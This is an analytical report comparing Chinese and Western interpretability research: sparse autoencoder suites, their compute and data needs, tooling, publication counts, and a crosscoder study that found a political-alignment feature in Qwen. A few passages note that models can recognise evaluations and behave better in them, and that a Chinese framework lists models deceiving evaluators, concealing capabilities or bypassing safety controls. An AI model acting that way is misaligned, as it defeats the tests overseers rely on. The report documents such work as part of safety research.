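The Zhejiang steering study had a Tencent co-author and a grant from a Tencent AI Lab research programme. It tested steering on Llama and Gemma, and controlled the reasoning length of a DeepSeek distilled model, but did not test any of Tencent's own models. Interpretability researchers at Fudan, Jilin and USTC have used DeepSeek's open models, but this does not show whether DeepSeek does such research itself. University papers are a poor guide to what DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu do internally, since a developer can use SAEs or probes on its own models without publishing the work.

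## What compute, data and software limit the work

Training an SAE takes far less text than training a language model, but the SAE learns from activations, which need much more storage than the text they come from. One activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, so it takes up 8,192 bytes, compared with only a few for the token that produced it.

### Storing activations

The Llama Scope paper considers a machine with 2 TB of storage that reads 500 MB per second. That machine can hold activations from one position in the model for about 244 million tokens, and read about 61,000 tokens' worth per second. Activations for the 800 million tokens used to train each Llama Scope R1 SAE would fill 6.6 TB. Storing activations for that many tokens at all four positions in all 32 layers would take about 840 TB.

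Storage capacity is a bigger problem than reading speed, because 840 TB of data cannot fit on a 2 TB disk. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 per second. A disk that supplies 61,000 activations per second would keep those chips busy about two-thirds of the time, which is wasteful but workable.

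Google DeepMind had the hardware to store everything. At 4 bytes per number, 8 billion tokens at one position in Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 TiB. The company stored 20 PiB for the whole project, more than 11,000 times the capacity of Fudan's example machine. It also built shared servers that each read one part of the data from disk and passed batches to several training jobs at once.

DeepMind calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. This mattered because it trained more than 2,000 SAEs at several sparsity levels and wanted to be able to retrain any of them. DeepMind adds that generating activations during training makes more sense for groups with limited disk space, slow disks or settings fixed in advance. Fudan had little storage and released only one sparsity level for each position and width, so its decision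 not to store activations is consistent with this advice.

### Generating activations during training

Fudan's training system works in three steps:

1. Each GPU holds a complete copy of Llama and runs it on different text.
2. The activations go into a buffer in memory, which shuffles them. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 activations would come from only four of Llama Scope's 1,024-token passages, and the SAE would learn from one small group of topics at a time.
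3. The GPUs share out the SAE's features. With eight GPUs, each one holds 16,384 of the 131,072 features in a wide SAE. Every GPU receives all the activations in the batch, calculates what its own features contribute, and adds this to the shared reconstruction.

Copying Llama is efficient because its weights never change, so the copies don't need to exchange updates. The SAE's weights change at every step, so if each GPU had its own copy of a wide SAE, the GPUs would have to exchange updates for 1.07 billion weights after every batch, or more than 2 GB at 2 bytes each. The activations for a batch of 4,096 take up only 34 MB. DeepMind also split all but its narrowest SAEs across chips for the same reason.

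He and colleagues say that one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, is enough to train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A rough calculation supports this. The model's weights take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each. Training a wide SAE with the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per SAE weight, or 17 GB, and a buffer of a million activations takes 8 GB. The total of 41 GB fits on the 80 GB version of the A100.

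Not storing activations saves disk space but requires recomputing them. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. To get an activation from Llama's middle layer, a GPU has to run half the model, which takes about 8 billion operations. Training a narrow SAE on that activation takes 1.6 billion more, and training a wide one takes 6.4 billion more. At half of an A100's peak speed, training a narrow SAE on 800 million tokens would take about 14 hours, including 11 hours to run Llama.

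A team can reduce this compute by training several SAEs in the same run. Training a suite of 256 separately means running Llama over the training text 256 times, and trying five sparsity levels instead of one would multiply that work by five. Fudan's system can therefore train a single SAE with little compute, but experimenting with settings across a whole suite takes a lot.

### How the suites compare in scale

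The dimensions given in *Qwen-Scope* imply a total of about 253 billion parameters for its 544 SAEs, compared with 172 billion for Llama Scope. The SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter model account for 107 billion of the Qwen-Scope total. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports training more than a trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data.

| Suite | Largest model covered | SAE parameters | Stored activations |
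|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 8B | 172 billion | Generated during training |
| Qwen-Scope | 35B | 253 billion | Undisclosed |
| Gemma Scope | 27B, three layers | Hundreds of billions | About 20 PiB |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 27B, every layer | Over 1 trillion | About 110 PB |

Parameter totals alone are a poor measure of compute, which also depends on how many tokens each SAE is trained on. DeepMind trained the first Gemma Scope on 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE, while Alibaba used 0.5 billion. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would appear about 500 times in Alibaba's training text and 8,000 times in a typical Gemma Scope run of 8 billion tokens. Alibaba's SAEs may therefore miss rare concepts that SAEs of the same width could have learned from more text.

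Lieberum and colleagues compare the first Gemma Scope's compute with GPT-3's and also put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Both comparisons give roughly 6 × 10²² operations, or about 73 days on 64 A100s at half their peak speed. If each Qwen-Scope SAE saw all 0.5 billion tokens once, the suite would have taken one to four days on the same machines, depending on whether Alibaba collected activations from all layers in one run or used a separate run for every SAE. By this estimate, Qwen-Scope used perhaps 1% to 6% as much compute as the first Gemma Scope, although it covers more models.

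Dictionaries that span several layers are much harder to scale than single-layer ones. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can write to its own layer and every later one, so a 32-layer model needs 528 sets of output directions, compared with 32 for ordinary transcoders. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that the number of parameters and the computation in the most straightforward implementation both grow with the square of the number of layers. They reduced the computation with code that skips inactive features, and shortened training by starting from finished single-layer dictionaries. They still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

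Fudan chose a 1.7-billion-parameter model for its complete replacement model. This choice is harder to attribute to a Chinese shortage of compute because Google also limited its most compute-intensive circuit-tracing dictionaries to very small models. Circuit tracing is practical on larger models with ordinary transcoders. *circuit-tracer* (2025), by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, describes a library that traces circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters on one GPU. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library leaves their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed.

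### Models with hundreds of billions of parameters

Fudan's training system is designed for language models that fit entirely on one GPU. At 2 bytes per parameter, an 80 GB A100 can hold at most 40 billion parameters, with no room left for the SAE. Llama 3.3 70B, one of two models covered in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, needs at least two A100s per copy. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need at least nine even at 1 byte per parameter.

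Goodfire says its two SAEs for R1 were the first public ones for a model of that size, but the SAEs are small. According to the settings file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the mathematics SAE has an input of 7,168 numbers, an expansion factor of 4 and 128 active features. That makes 28,672 features and about 411 million weights, less than half the number of weights in one of Llama Scope's wide SAEs. A single GPU could train it if the activations were computed elsewhere.

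Goodfire describes running R1 at scale as an engineering challenge and used its own inference engine to do it. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains some of the difficulty. Large models usually run on inference servers, programs designed to generate text quickly. These servers often record a fixed sequence of GPU operations in advance and replay it, so it is difficult to insert code that copies out activations only when a researcher wants them.

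Collecting activations is in one respect easier than serving users, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process many tokens of a finished text in parallel. Researchers can therefore generate the model's answers first and collect activations later by running the finished text back through the model. They can also optimise their software solely for processing existing text.

A complete SAE suite for R1, which has 61 layers, would be much larger than Goodfire's two SAEs, but its size depends on the design. Llama Scope's design, with four positions per layer and expansion factors of 8 and 32, would require about a trillion parameters, roughly the size of Gemma Scope 2. Qwen-Scope's design for dense models, which covers only the residual stream with an expansion factor of 16, would require about 100 billion parameters at one sparsity level, less than half of what Alibaba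 has already trained.

The main obstacles to the smaller suite are therefore GPU memory and engineering skill. A university lab would need exclusive use of one or two large GPU servers and someone able to modify an inference server. Alibaba has both, and since it trained a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, it can also run one that size. It probably stopped at 35 billion because it had other priorities.

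### Training text

Fudan had plenty of text. The team used 800 million tokens for each R1 SAE, equivalent to about 0.1% of SlimPajama. But Fudan lacked Llama's pretraining data because Meta has not released it. Alibaba could sample from Qwen's own pretraining data, and DeepMind could do nearly the same for Gemma. Model developers have this advantage over universities in any country.

The advantage could matter because an SAE can't learn a feature that its training text never activates. If a model handles Thai well but the SAE's training text contains hardly any, the dictionary will have few features for Thai. Some evidence suggests the problem is modest in practice. Deng and colleagues found features for other languages in Llama Scope, even though its training text, SlimPajama, is mostly English. But their study looked for very common concepts, since a single sentence is enough to activate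 a feature for French. Features for specialised topics in French would be a harder test.

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much an SAE gains from training on the model's original pretraining text instead of public text. Alibaba could measure this by training two SAEs on the same layer of a Qwen model, one on public text and one on its own pretraining text, and comparing how well each reconstructs activations on new documents of many kinds.

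Outside groups are at less of a disadvantage with chat and reasoning models. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets and had the Gemma models write the answers. Any lab that can run a model can produce this kind of training text, although generating hundreds of millions of tokens adds to computing costs.

### Software

OpenMOSS trains its dictionaries with its own library, llamascopium (formerly Language-Model-SAEs). The library supports ordinary SAEs, Lorsa, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, and can spread each across many GPUs. OpenMOSS says that SAELens, a Western open-source library for training SAEs, strongly influenced the design of its training pipeline. It also says that its code relies heavily on TransformerLens, another Western open-source project, which lets researchers read and change a model's activations.

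Western researchers depend on the same tools. Hanna and colleagues also use TransformerLens by default, and they point out that it works only with models that someone has added to it. It supports Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but a Chinese lab with an unusual new architecture would have to write the support itself or use another library. Because the code is open, nobody can easily withdraw the versions that Fudan already uses. Maintenance is the more practical problem, since an earlier release of the Fudan team's library included a modified copy of TransformerLens, which the team had to maintain along with its own code.

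In that release of *Language Model SAEs*, from late 2025 or early 2026, the maintainers also warned that the examples were out of date and that some ways of splitting work across GPUs had stopped working "due to lack of bandwidth". They probably meant staff time rather than network capacity, because they promise in the next sentence to organise recent updates better and get everything working soon. The warning was gone by the 2026 release under the new name.

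Both releases offer an installation option for Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. This helps any lab with Ascend hardware, including those that can't buy Nvidia chips because of US export controls. But OpenMOSS doesn't explain why it added the option or report training speeds. The option alone isn't evidence that the team trained any published suite on Ascend chips, or that export controls affected its work. A published comparison of training time and final reconstruction error for the same SAE on an Ascend chip and an A100 would show whether Ascend is a practical substitute.

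### Judge models and hosting

Automated labelling also makes the work dependent on American companies. Fudan used GPT-4o to score Llama Scope's features and Claude Sonnet 4 in its study of training. OpenAI does not offer its API in mainland China and began blocking traffic from there in July 2024. Llama Scope came out three months later, so the restriction did not prevent the team from using GPT-4o, but it could still make the work slower or less predictable.

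Some of the labelling also happens outside China. Neuronpedia shows labels written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for Llama Scope R1 features, and its menu offers Claude Haiku 4.5 for writing new labels. Fudan's dictionary can therefore have machine-written labels even if nobody at Fudan has access to either model.

A Chinese lab could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek as its judge, since it can run both on its own machines. The main drawback is that scores from different judges aren't comparable. If GPT-4o gives one suite an average of 4.1 out of 5 and Qwen gives another 3.8, the difference may come from the judges. The lab can solve this by having both judges score the same few hundred features from each suite.

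Cost is probably a bigger constraint than access. If labelling one feature takes 3,000 tokens of examples and instructions, labelling all 21 million features in Llama Scope takes 63 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $63,000, and testing the labels' accuracy would add to the cost. This may be why groups score small samples, and a Western university would face the same constraint.

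Both Chinese suites depend partly on foreign sites for distribution. Neuronpedia lists Llama Scope, Llama Scope R1 and Qwen-Scope alongside releases by OpenAI and Goodfire, and Hugging Face, an American company, hosts the weights for all three Chinese releases. Alibaba also distributes Qwen-Scope through ModelScope, its own model-sharing site, so users in China have a domestic source for it. Losing Neuronpedia would harm users more than losing one download site. The weights are easy to copy, but without Neuronpedia's searchable pages of labels and examples, users would have to run the model and the SAE over millions of tokens themselves.

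### Compute and staff time

OpenMOSS says that its storage is limited and that limited "bandwidth" has left parts of its library broken. It may also be short of GPUs, but that is an inference from what the team has and hasn't trained.

It is reasonable to infer that compute limits the training of very wide dictionaries. A dictionary as wide as Anthropic's largest, with 34 million features, would have about 280 billion weights on Llama's activations, more than all the SAEs in Llama Scope combined. At 16 bytes per weight, it would take 56 A100s just to hold it during training. Each of the million-feature SAEs that Fudan trained on a single layer would need two. Compute probably also explains why Llama Scope has only one sparsity level, since each additional level would require training the whole suite again.

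Limited compute explains much less about what is missing from the releases, such as quality tests and documentation for Llama Scope R1. DeepMind measured Delta LM loss for Gemma Scope on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Running the same test on all 96 Llama Scope R1 SAEs would take around six hours on one A100, and writing a short README would take no computing time. The omissions are probably due to a lack of staff time, or to academics getting more credit for a new paper than for documenting an old release.

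The OpenMOSS and DeepMind teams seem similar in size. OpenMOSS lists eight authors for its library. DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope credits eight contributors and two advisers, though it also thanks more than twenty other people, some of them at Neuronpedia. The larger difference may be in the support each team had. DeepMind's group could build on the company's storage and chips. Callum McDougall, who led most of the work on Gemma Scope 2, adapted training code that colleagues had written for the first suite. Members of the small OpenMOSS team at Fudan developed Lorsa, investigated dead features and ran the training studies while also maintaining the library.

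A lack of research expertise is the least convincing explanation, given the team's work on attention. Skill in engineering for models spread over many GPUs may be scarcer, since that part of the library broke. Specialists also make mistakes with releases. According to Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, the company first uploaded an incorrect version of one of its two R1 SAEs and had to replace it.

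A few more GPUs would let OpenMOSS train wider dictionaries at more sparsity levels, but one or two full-time engineers would probably do more to make its releases reliable. Alibaba has plenty of GPUs and engineers. Measuring Delta LM loss for all 544 Qwen-Scope SAEs on DeepMind's 2.1 million tokens would take roughly 40 hours on one A100, so a shortage of compute can't explain why those figures are missing.

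## How the Chinese and Western records compare

Fudan and Alibaba work under conditions too different for a single verdict on "China" to fit either. It is fairer to compare Fudan and Tsinghua with Western universities, and Alibaba with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Evidence with known dates is available for five measures, though more for some than for others: how many papers each side publishes, how large the models it studies are, how much of the work is original, who else uses it, and whether developers use it to judge a model's safety before release.

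### Volume of papers

An online map of research by the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of a think tank at Georgetown University, provides one piece of evidence that China is largely absent from the field. The map sorts the world's scientific papers into nearly 92,000 clusters by citations and text similarity. In a comment on the newsletter Logogram, a reader listed the clusters in which AI safety papers make up between 30% and 64% of the total. Mechanistic interpretability was among eleven clusters with a Chinese share of 10% or less. Eight others had a share above 10%, including one on explainability and three on adversarial robustness and backdoors.

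The filter includes any cluster with a Chinese share from 0% to 10%, so it doesn't establish that the eleven clusters have no Chinese presence, as the reader described them. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that 12% of all AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had Chinese-affiliated authors, so a cluster at 9% would be only slightly below average.

A bigger problem is that much of what the reader saw probably predates Fudan's first SAE paper, from February 2024. The comment is undated, but it can't be older than August 2025, because it appears under Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which refers to the late release of GPT-5. Many of the map's figures cover the previous five years, and ETO's *Documentation* advises caution about the latest one or two because records arrive late. ETO also leaves out papers that appear only in Chinese journals, though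 this matters less in a field whose Chinese groups publish mostly in English. The map is decent evidence that Chinese researchers came late to the field, but it doesn't reliably show how many work in it now.

Nobody seems to have published a newer count by country for mechanistic interpretability. A keyword search in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. It must have missed most of the field, because Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers on sparse coding alone. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the field's workshop at NeurIPS 2025. None of these figures is broken down by country, but counting the affiliations on the workshops' accepted papers would provide a breakdown.

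Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China had become the largest contributor to NeurIPS, which covers all of machine learning, and was growing faster than any other region. They relied on the affiliations that authors had registered on a submissions site. AI World, which published the count, has since adopted a method it considers more robust.

The best monthly counts of Chinese AI safety papers come from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks Chinese research. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that Concordia's database held over 700 papers for April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* puts the figure at 50 to 60 a month by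 mid-2026. If Concordia counted the same way throughout, output has more than tripled since early 2024.

It is unclear how much of that growth is in interpretability. The newsletter listed 12 technical papers in spring 2026, and two have titles that are clearly about model internals. They are Shanghai AI Lab's *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* and a paper led by Peking University on reactivating hidden safety mechanisms. Five of the others deal with AI agents. The editors chose these papers, so two in twelve is not an estimate of interpretability's share of the research, but agents seem to account for much of the recent increase.

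ETO's figures also give a rough measure of influence. American authors appear on 30% of AI safety articles and 44% of the most cited tenth, while Chinese authors appear on 12% and 18%. Both shares rise by about half, so a Chinese paper was roughly as likely as an American one to be highly cited, and the American lead came from publishing more papers. These figures end in 2023 and use a very broad definition of safety.

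Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most. Tsinghua came fifth and was the only institution in the top ten from outside the United States, so no Chinese company was in it.

### Size of the models

Universities in China and the West work on models of about the same size, mostly whichever open models fit on their GPUs. Llama Scope covers a model with 8 billion parameters, and Stanford's AxBench used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion. Tsinghua's hallucination study included models with up to 70 billion, but it examined individual neurons, which requires much less training than a suite of SAEs.

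Companies are harder to rank because the ranking depends on whether work on another company's model counts. Alibaba's largest model with published SAEs has 35 billion parameters, compared with 27 billion for Google's, but it uses only about 3 billion per token. Goodfire trained two SAEs on a much larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, but it traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product. No Chinese developer has published anything similar on its own flagship model.

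Model size matters because it affects what researchers can find. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint report on circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that studies of small models have often found less exciting mechanisms than Anthropic found in Haiku, where researchers saw signs of planning and of a mechanism that suppresses hallucinations. Gemma 2 2B, for example, goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin as expected, but it also uses shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Fudan's complete replacement model has 1.7 billion parameters, so it probably has the same limitation.

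### Original methods and replications

The Fudan team at first adapted Western methods within months of their publication, but the gap later grew. The team's complete replacement models came nearly eleven months after Anthropic published its attribution graphs in March 2025, though they added a part that Anthropic's original lacked.

In the joint report, written before Fudan's release, Lindsey and other Western researchers mention a proposed extension that accounts for attention and say that nobody had yet reproduced it on an open-source model. The Fudan team then did so for Qwen3-1.7B, using its own method. Lorsa and the fix for dead attention features are also original, and the team's work on features shared between models appeared at about the same time as similar Western work. Fudan's record compares well with those of most Western university groups.

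The Chinese record is also largely the work of one team, OpenMOSS at Fudan. Zhejiang and USTC have contributed steering methods, and Tsinghua a way to find neurons, but hardly anyone in China outside OpenMOSS has built new kinds of sparse dictionary. China could lose its lead in explaining attention if a few people left Fudan.

The West also has more people checking one another's results. For the joint report, four teams split the training and testing of eleven types of transcoder. They found that cross-layer transcoders beat single-layer ones even with equal numbers of parameters, and that skip connections, an alternative that needs less compute and had looked promising, didn't help on GPT-2. Their rule of thumb is that a transcoder should have five to ten times as many active features as the researcher wants in the finished graph, because pruning the graph afterwards works better than training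 for extreme sparsity. Fudan could use all of these findings, but it had nobody to share such work with when it built Llama Scope, and the team ended up comparing its improvements with a baseline that it suspected had a bug.

Among companies, Western labs invented nearly all the basic tools. Alibaba's SAEs have a standard Top-k design, but the company uses them in original ways, such as penalising a language feature during fine-tuning or amplifying repetition to make bad examples for reinforcement learning. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published little as detailed about using SAEs in routine model development, though they may well do it in private.

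### Who uses the Chinese tools

Llama Scope's clearest research users are Chinese. Deng and colleagues, some of whom later built Qwen-Scope, used it to find language features, and the Zhejiang group used it for steering. Outside researchers have sometimes not used Fudan's suites even when they had a good opportunity to, as in SAEBench and in Ma and colleagues' study of reasoning features.

Lorsa has done better. When Neuronpedia added Fudan's graphs in April 2026, Lin and colleagues had to build a new type of node and a separate kind of dashboard for them, a bigger commitment than hosting another set of weights. Anyone can now generate a graph without installing anything. It is too early to say whether researchers will build on it, and no independent study seems to have used Lorsa graphs to explain a behaviour. The same is true of Qwen-Scope, which Neuronpedia also hosts.

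Chinese groups, by contrast, routinely use Western tools such as Gemma Scope and TransformerLens.

Personal contact may explain part of this. Lin (2025) announced the joint report on 6 August 2025 in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* and named five participants, none of them Chinese: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Lin also says Anthropic had spent significant time helping other organisations implement its method properly. Groups that learn a method only from papers and code don't get that kind of help.

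The guest list for a single report is weak evidence, since the report's authors may have invited people they knew. But a 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues fits the same pattern. Its 27 authors are at universities and companies in several countries, and none lists a mainland Chinese institution. The Cognitive Revolution gives an example of this uneven attention. One large Chinese technology company runs an agent that reads American AI safety discussions and writes a report on them every day, while no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at a leading Chinese university.

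### Western studies of Chinese models

Western researchers use Chinese models much more than Chinese interpretability tools. Anthropic's fellows trained transcoders for Qwen3-4B, which became one of the first models on Neuronpedia's circuit tracer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) looked for concepts that a Chinese model has and an American one lacks. Jiralerspong was an Anthropic fellow at the Université de Montréal, and Bricken works at Anthropic.

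They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Ordinary crosscoders are biased against finding differences. A feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one of them, so training favours shared features. Researchers usually look for one-sided features afterwards, by comparing the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions:

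R_A = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A feature that exists only in model A scores 1, and a feature whose directions are equally long in both models scores 0.5. The 500 most Llama-specific features averaged 0.89, which means their Qwen directions were still roughly an eighth as long as their Llama directions.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the dictionary into three groups before training starts. One group can rebuild only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third can rebuild both. The features in A's group receive no training signal from B's errors, so training doesn't push them towards a compromise between the two models. The researchers trained it on 100 million matched pairs of activations from the models' middle layers.

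In Qwen, researchers found a feature they named "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Adding or subtracting its direction switched censorship and pro-government answers on or off for topics sensitive in China. In Llama, they found an "American exceptionalism" feature. Amplifying it made the model claim American superiority, but suppressing it had no interpretable effect, so the causal evidence for this feature is weaker. GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. An ordinary crosscoder trained on Qwen and Llama found only one broad version of the Party feature, while the new design found several narrower ones.

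The new design can also label a shared concept as exclusive, because it has reserved places to fill. In a test on artificial data, it found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually produced more false alarms. To check the features from real models, the researchers trained a separate linear map from one model's activation space to the other's and used it to translate each feature's direction. If steering with the translated direction produced the same behaviour in the second model, the feature wasn't exclusive. The new crosscoder's features passed this check more often than the ordinary one's.

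The finding is convincing as a description of how Qwen3-8B behaves. However, DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B's base, so finding Party alignment in both does not count as two independent observations. Alibaba may have trained the behaviour in deliberately, or the model may have absorbed it from Chinese text, and the comparison can't show which. Qwen-Scope includes SAEs for the base version of Qwen3-8B, so researchers could check whether a similar feature was already there before chat training.

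Fudan's study of Pythia and Mamba had found no feature specific to either architecture. That is compatible with the Qwen and Llama result, because Pythia and Mamba have different architectures but the same training data, while Qwen and Llama are both Transformers trained on different data. Political features probably reflect a model's training data, regardless of its architecture.

### What changed in Western research

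Chinese groups adopted SAEs in 2024, and some Western labs have since moved part of their effort elsewhere. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary source, Google DeepMind decided in March 2025 to give SAEs a lower priority. The decision followed the company's own negative results on SAEs, but Google still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. It apparently still thought SAEs worth providing to others, even if they were no longer its main line of research.

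Researchers also disagree about what interpretability is for. "Pragmatic" researchers use lightweight tools such as probes and steering on concrete safety problems, and measure progress on test tasks. "Ambitious" researchers still want a complete account of how a model works. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed their third workshop, for ICML, around this debate. The pragmatic approach has attracted a lot of attention but few papers so far. Shallow Review lists 3 for it, compared with 44 for sparse coding. Chinese labs do both kinds of work. Fudan's replacement models fit the ambitious approach, and Alibaba's training methods fit the pragmatic one, though they are meant more to improve the product than to make it safer.

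Other Western groups are trying to avoid separate dictionaries. OpenAI trained a Transformer with sparse weights so that its own parts might be readable. Lin and colleagues released a viewer for it in April 2026 and warned that the work wasn't fully validated. The model writes only Python code, so nobody knows yet whether the approach would suit a general assistant. Neuronpedia also lists natural language autoencoders as a new tool. Barez and colleagues devote a chapter to related methods that describe a model's internal states in ordinary language. LatentQA, for example, fine-tunes a language model to put activations into words. Such methods could spare researchers from reading long lists of labelled features, but a fluent description can be wrong and may be no easier to check than a feature's label.

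Western researchers have also become more critical of their own sparse dictionaries, and their criticisms apply to Fudan's too. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Other researchers have presented evidence that Transformers store numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, but attribution graphs of the same task show something more like a lookup table. Fudan's arithmetic heads in Llama, which respond to ranges of numbers or last digits, look similar. Each head could be a short segment of a continuous curve that Lorsa can only represent in pieces. If so, the heads correctly show which information moves but not how the model represents it.

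### Interpretability in safety decisions

The companies differ most clearly in what they do before releasing a model. Anthropic used model diffing, which compares a model's internal representations between versions, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document that reports the model's capabilities and safety tests. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used the method to track how behaviours linked to evaluation awareness emerged during training. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, and its answers alone may not reveal this. Interpretability evidence was therefore part of the assessment, though the example doesn't show how much it influenced the decision to release the model.

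No Chinese developer appears to have published anything similar. Most publish few safety results of any kind. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases made by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had a published safety test result for that specific model, and nine had one at or before launch.

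Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis counted strictly, ignoring general statements about safety training and not crediting a flagship's results to its smaller versions. SemiAnalysis also included 116 research models, for which developers might not be expected to publish safety tests. It gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6% can't be used to compare the two countries. It also stressed that companies may run tests without publishing them. DeepSeek, for instance, says it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests. Colville similarly writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal tests, which leaves their technical papers as one of the few sources.

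Alibaba comes closest to an exception. It used SAE features to find gaps in safety training data, then measured how filling them changed Qwen3-8B's refusals. But it had released that model about a year earlier, so the experiment tested a training method rather than a new model's readiness for release.

Chinese policy provides a reason to do more interpretability research. TC260, the country's main cybersecurity standards committee, prepared the latest AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026. It lists the risks that models will deceive evaluators, conceal their capabilities or bypass safety controls. Behavioural tests are weakest against these risks, and Barez and colleagues make the same argument for looking inside models. But the Indian Express reports that the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capabilities, and that China's binding rules deal mainly with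 applications and their effects on users. Neither of the two news reports on the framework mentions a role for interpretability. Concordia's account of a separate 90-page TC260 report on AI agents describes limits on what agents may do and ways to intervene in a running system, but doesn't mention examining a model's activations.

Chinese scientists name interpretability as a goal. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, and six co-authors listed "model uninterpretability" among the sources of risk from advanced AI in 2021. Shanghai AI Lab's roadmap for trustworthy AI includes mechanistic interpretability, though Logogram points out that the roadmap presents a research aim as if it were a finished technique. In its 2024 report, Concordia judged Chinese interpretability research to be more limited than Chinese work in other areas of safety. Llama Scope came out five months later,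 so that judgement needs updating.

### The case that the gap is closing

In 2024, Fudan University was adapting SAE designs from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 2026, it had a working method for explaining attention in an open model, and a Western site had rebuilt part of its interface to display it. Fudan did this with far less computing power than Google, and leading conferences accepted the team's papers. If the best Chinese group can go from adapting methods to supplying them in two years, others can follow, especially while the number of Chinese safety papers is rising fast.

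Alibaba's record also supports this conclusion. It released SAEs for seven models and published controlled experiments on using the SAEs in training, with results good enough to matter commercially. It has the weights, training snapshots and original data for every Qwen model. It could therefore repeat Anthropic's comparison of training stages on its next model without inventing anything, and on this view the main thing missing is a decision to do it.

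The Western change of direction also gives this argument some support. If SAEs turn out to be less useful than researchers hoped in 2024, Google's and Anthropic's larger dictionaries give them less of a lead. Newer methods, such as describing activations in words, are new enough for Chinese groups to join early.

### The case that it is not

The opposing argument is that Chinese groups are closing a gap that mattered more in 2024. Qwen-Scope came out about a year after DeepMind had lowered the priority of SAEs, and Anthropic had moved on to tracing circuits in commercial models and comparing models in safety assessments. Anthropic's researchers can study unreleased models and report their findings to the people who decide whether to release them. No Chinese company has shown that it does this, and a university can't do it alone, however good its methods are.

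Western groups also benefit from sharing code, dividing up experiments and correcting one another's mistakes, while Chinese groups mostly don't. Fudan contributes to this exchange mainly through papers and downloads. Lack of funding makes similar collaboration harder to build in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety organisations there have almost no funding and that graduates find few jobs in the field. The number of Chinese safety papers has risen, but much of the increase may concern agents, and more papers would not by themselves produce tools that other people use.

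Both sides of the debate over whether China is closing the gap would probably agree that Chinese and Western universities study models of similar size. They would probably also agree that Chinese output is growing, though neither can say what share of interpretability papers it makes up. They disagree about original methods, use by outsiders and safety decisions. Fudan's work on attention is the best evidence that the gap is closing, and the lack of any published Chinese safety assessment that uses interpretability is the best evidence that it isn't. The first concerns a university and the second concerns companies, so both sides can be right.

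| Measure | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of papers | No count by country for this field. In AI safety as a whole, Tsinghua ranked fifth for 2018–2023, behind Carnegie Mellon and Stanford | Google ranked first for 2018–2023, and no Chinese company reached the top ten |
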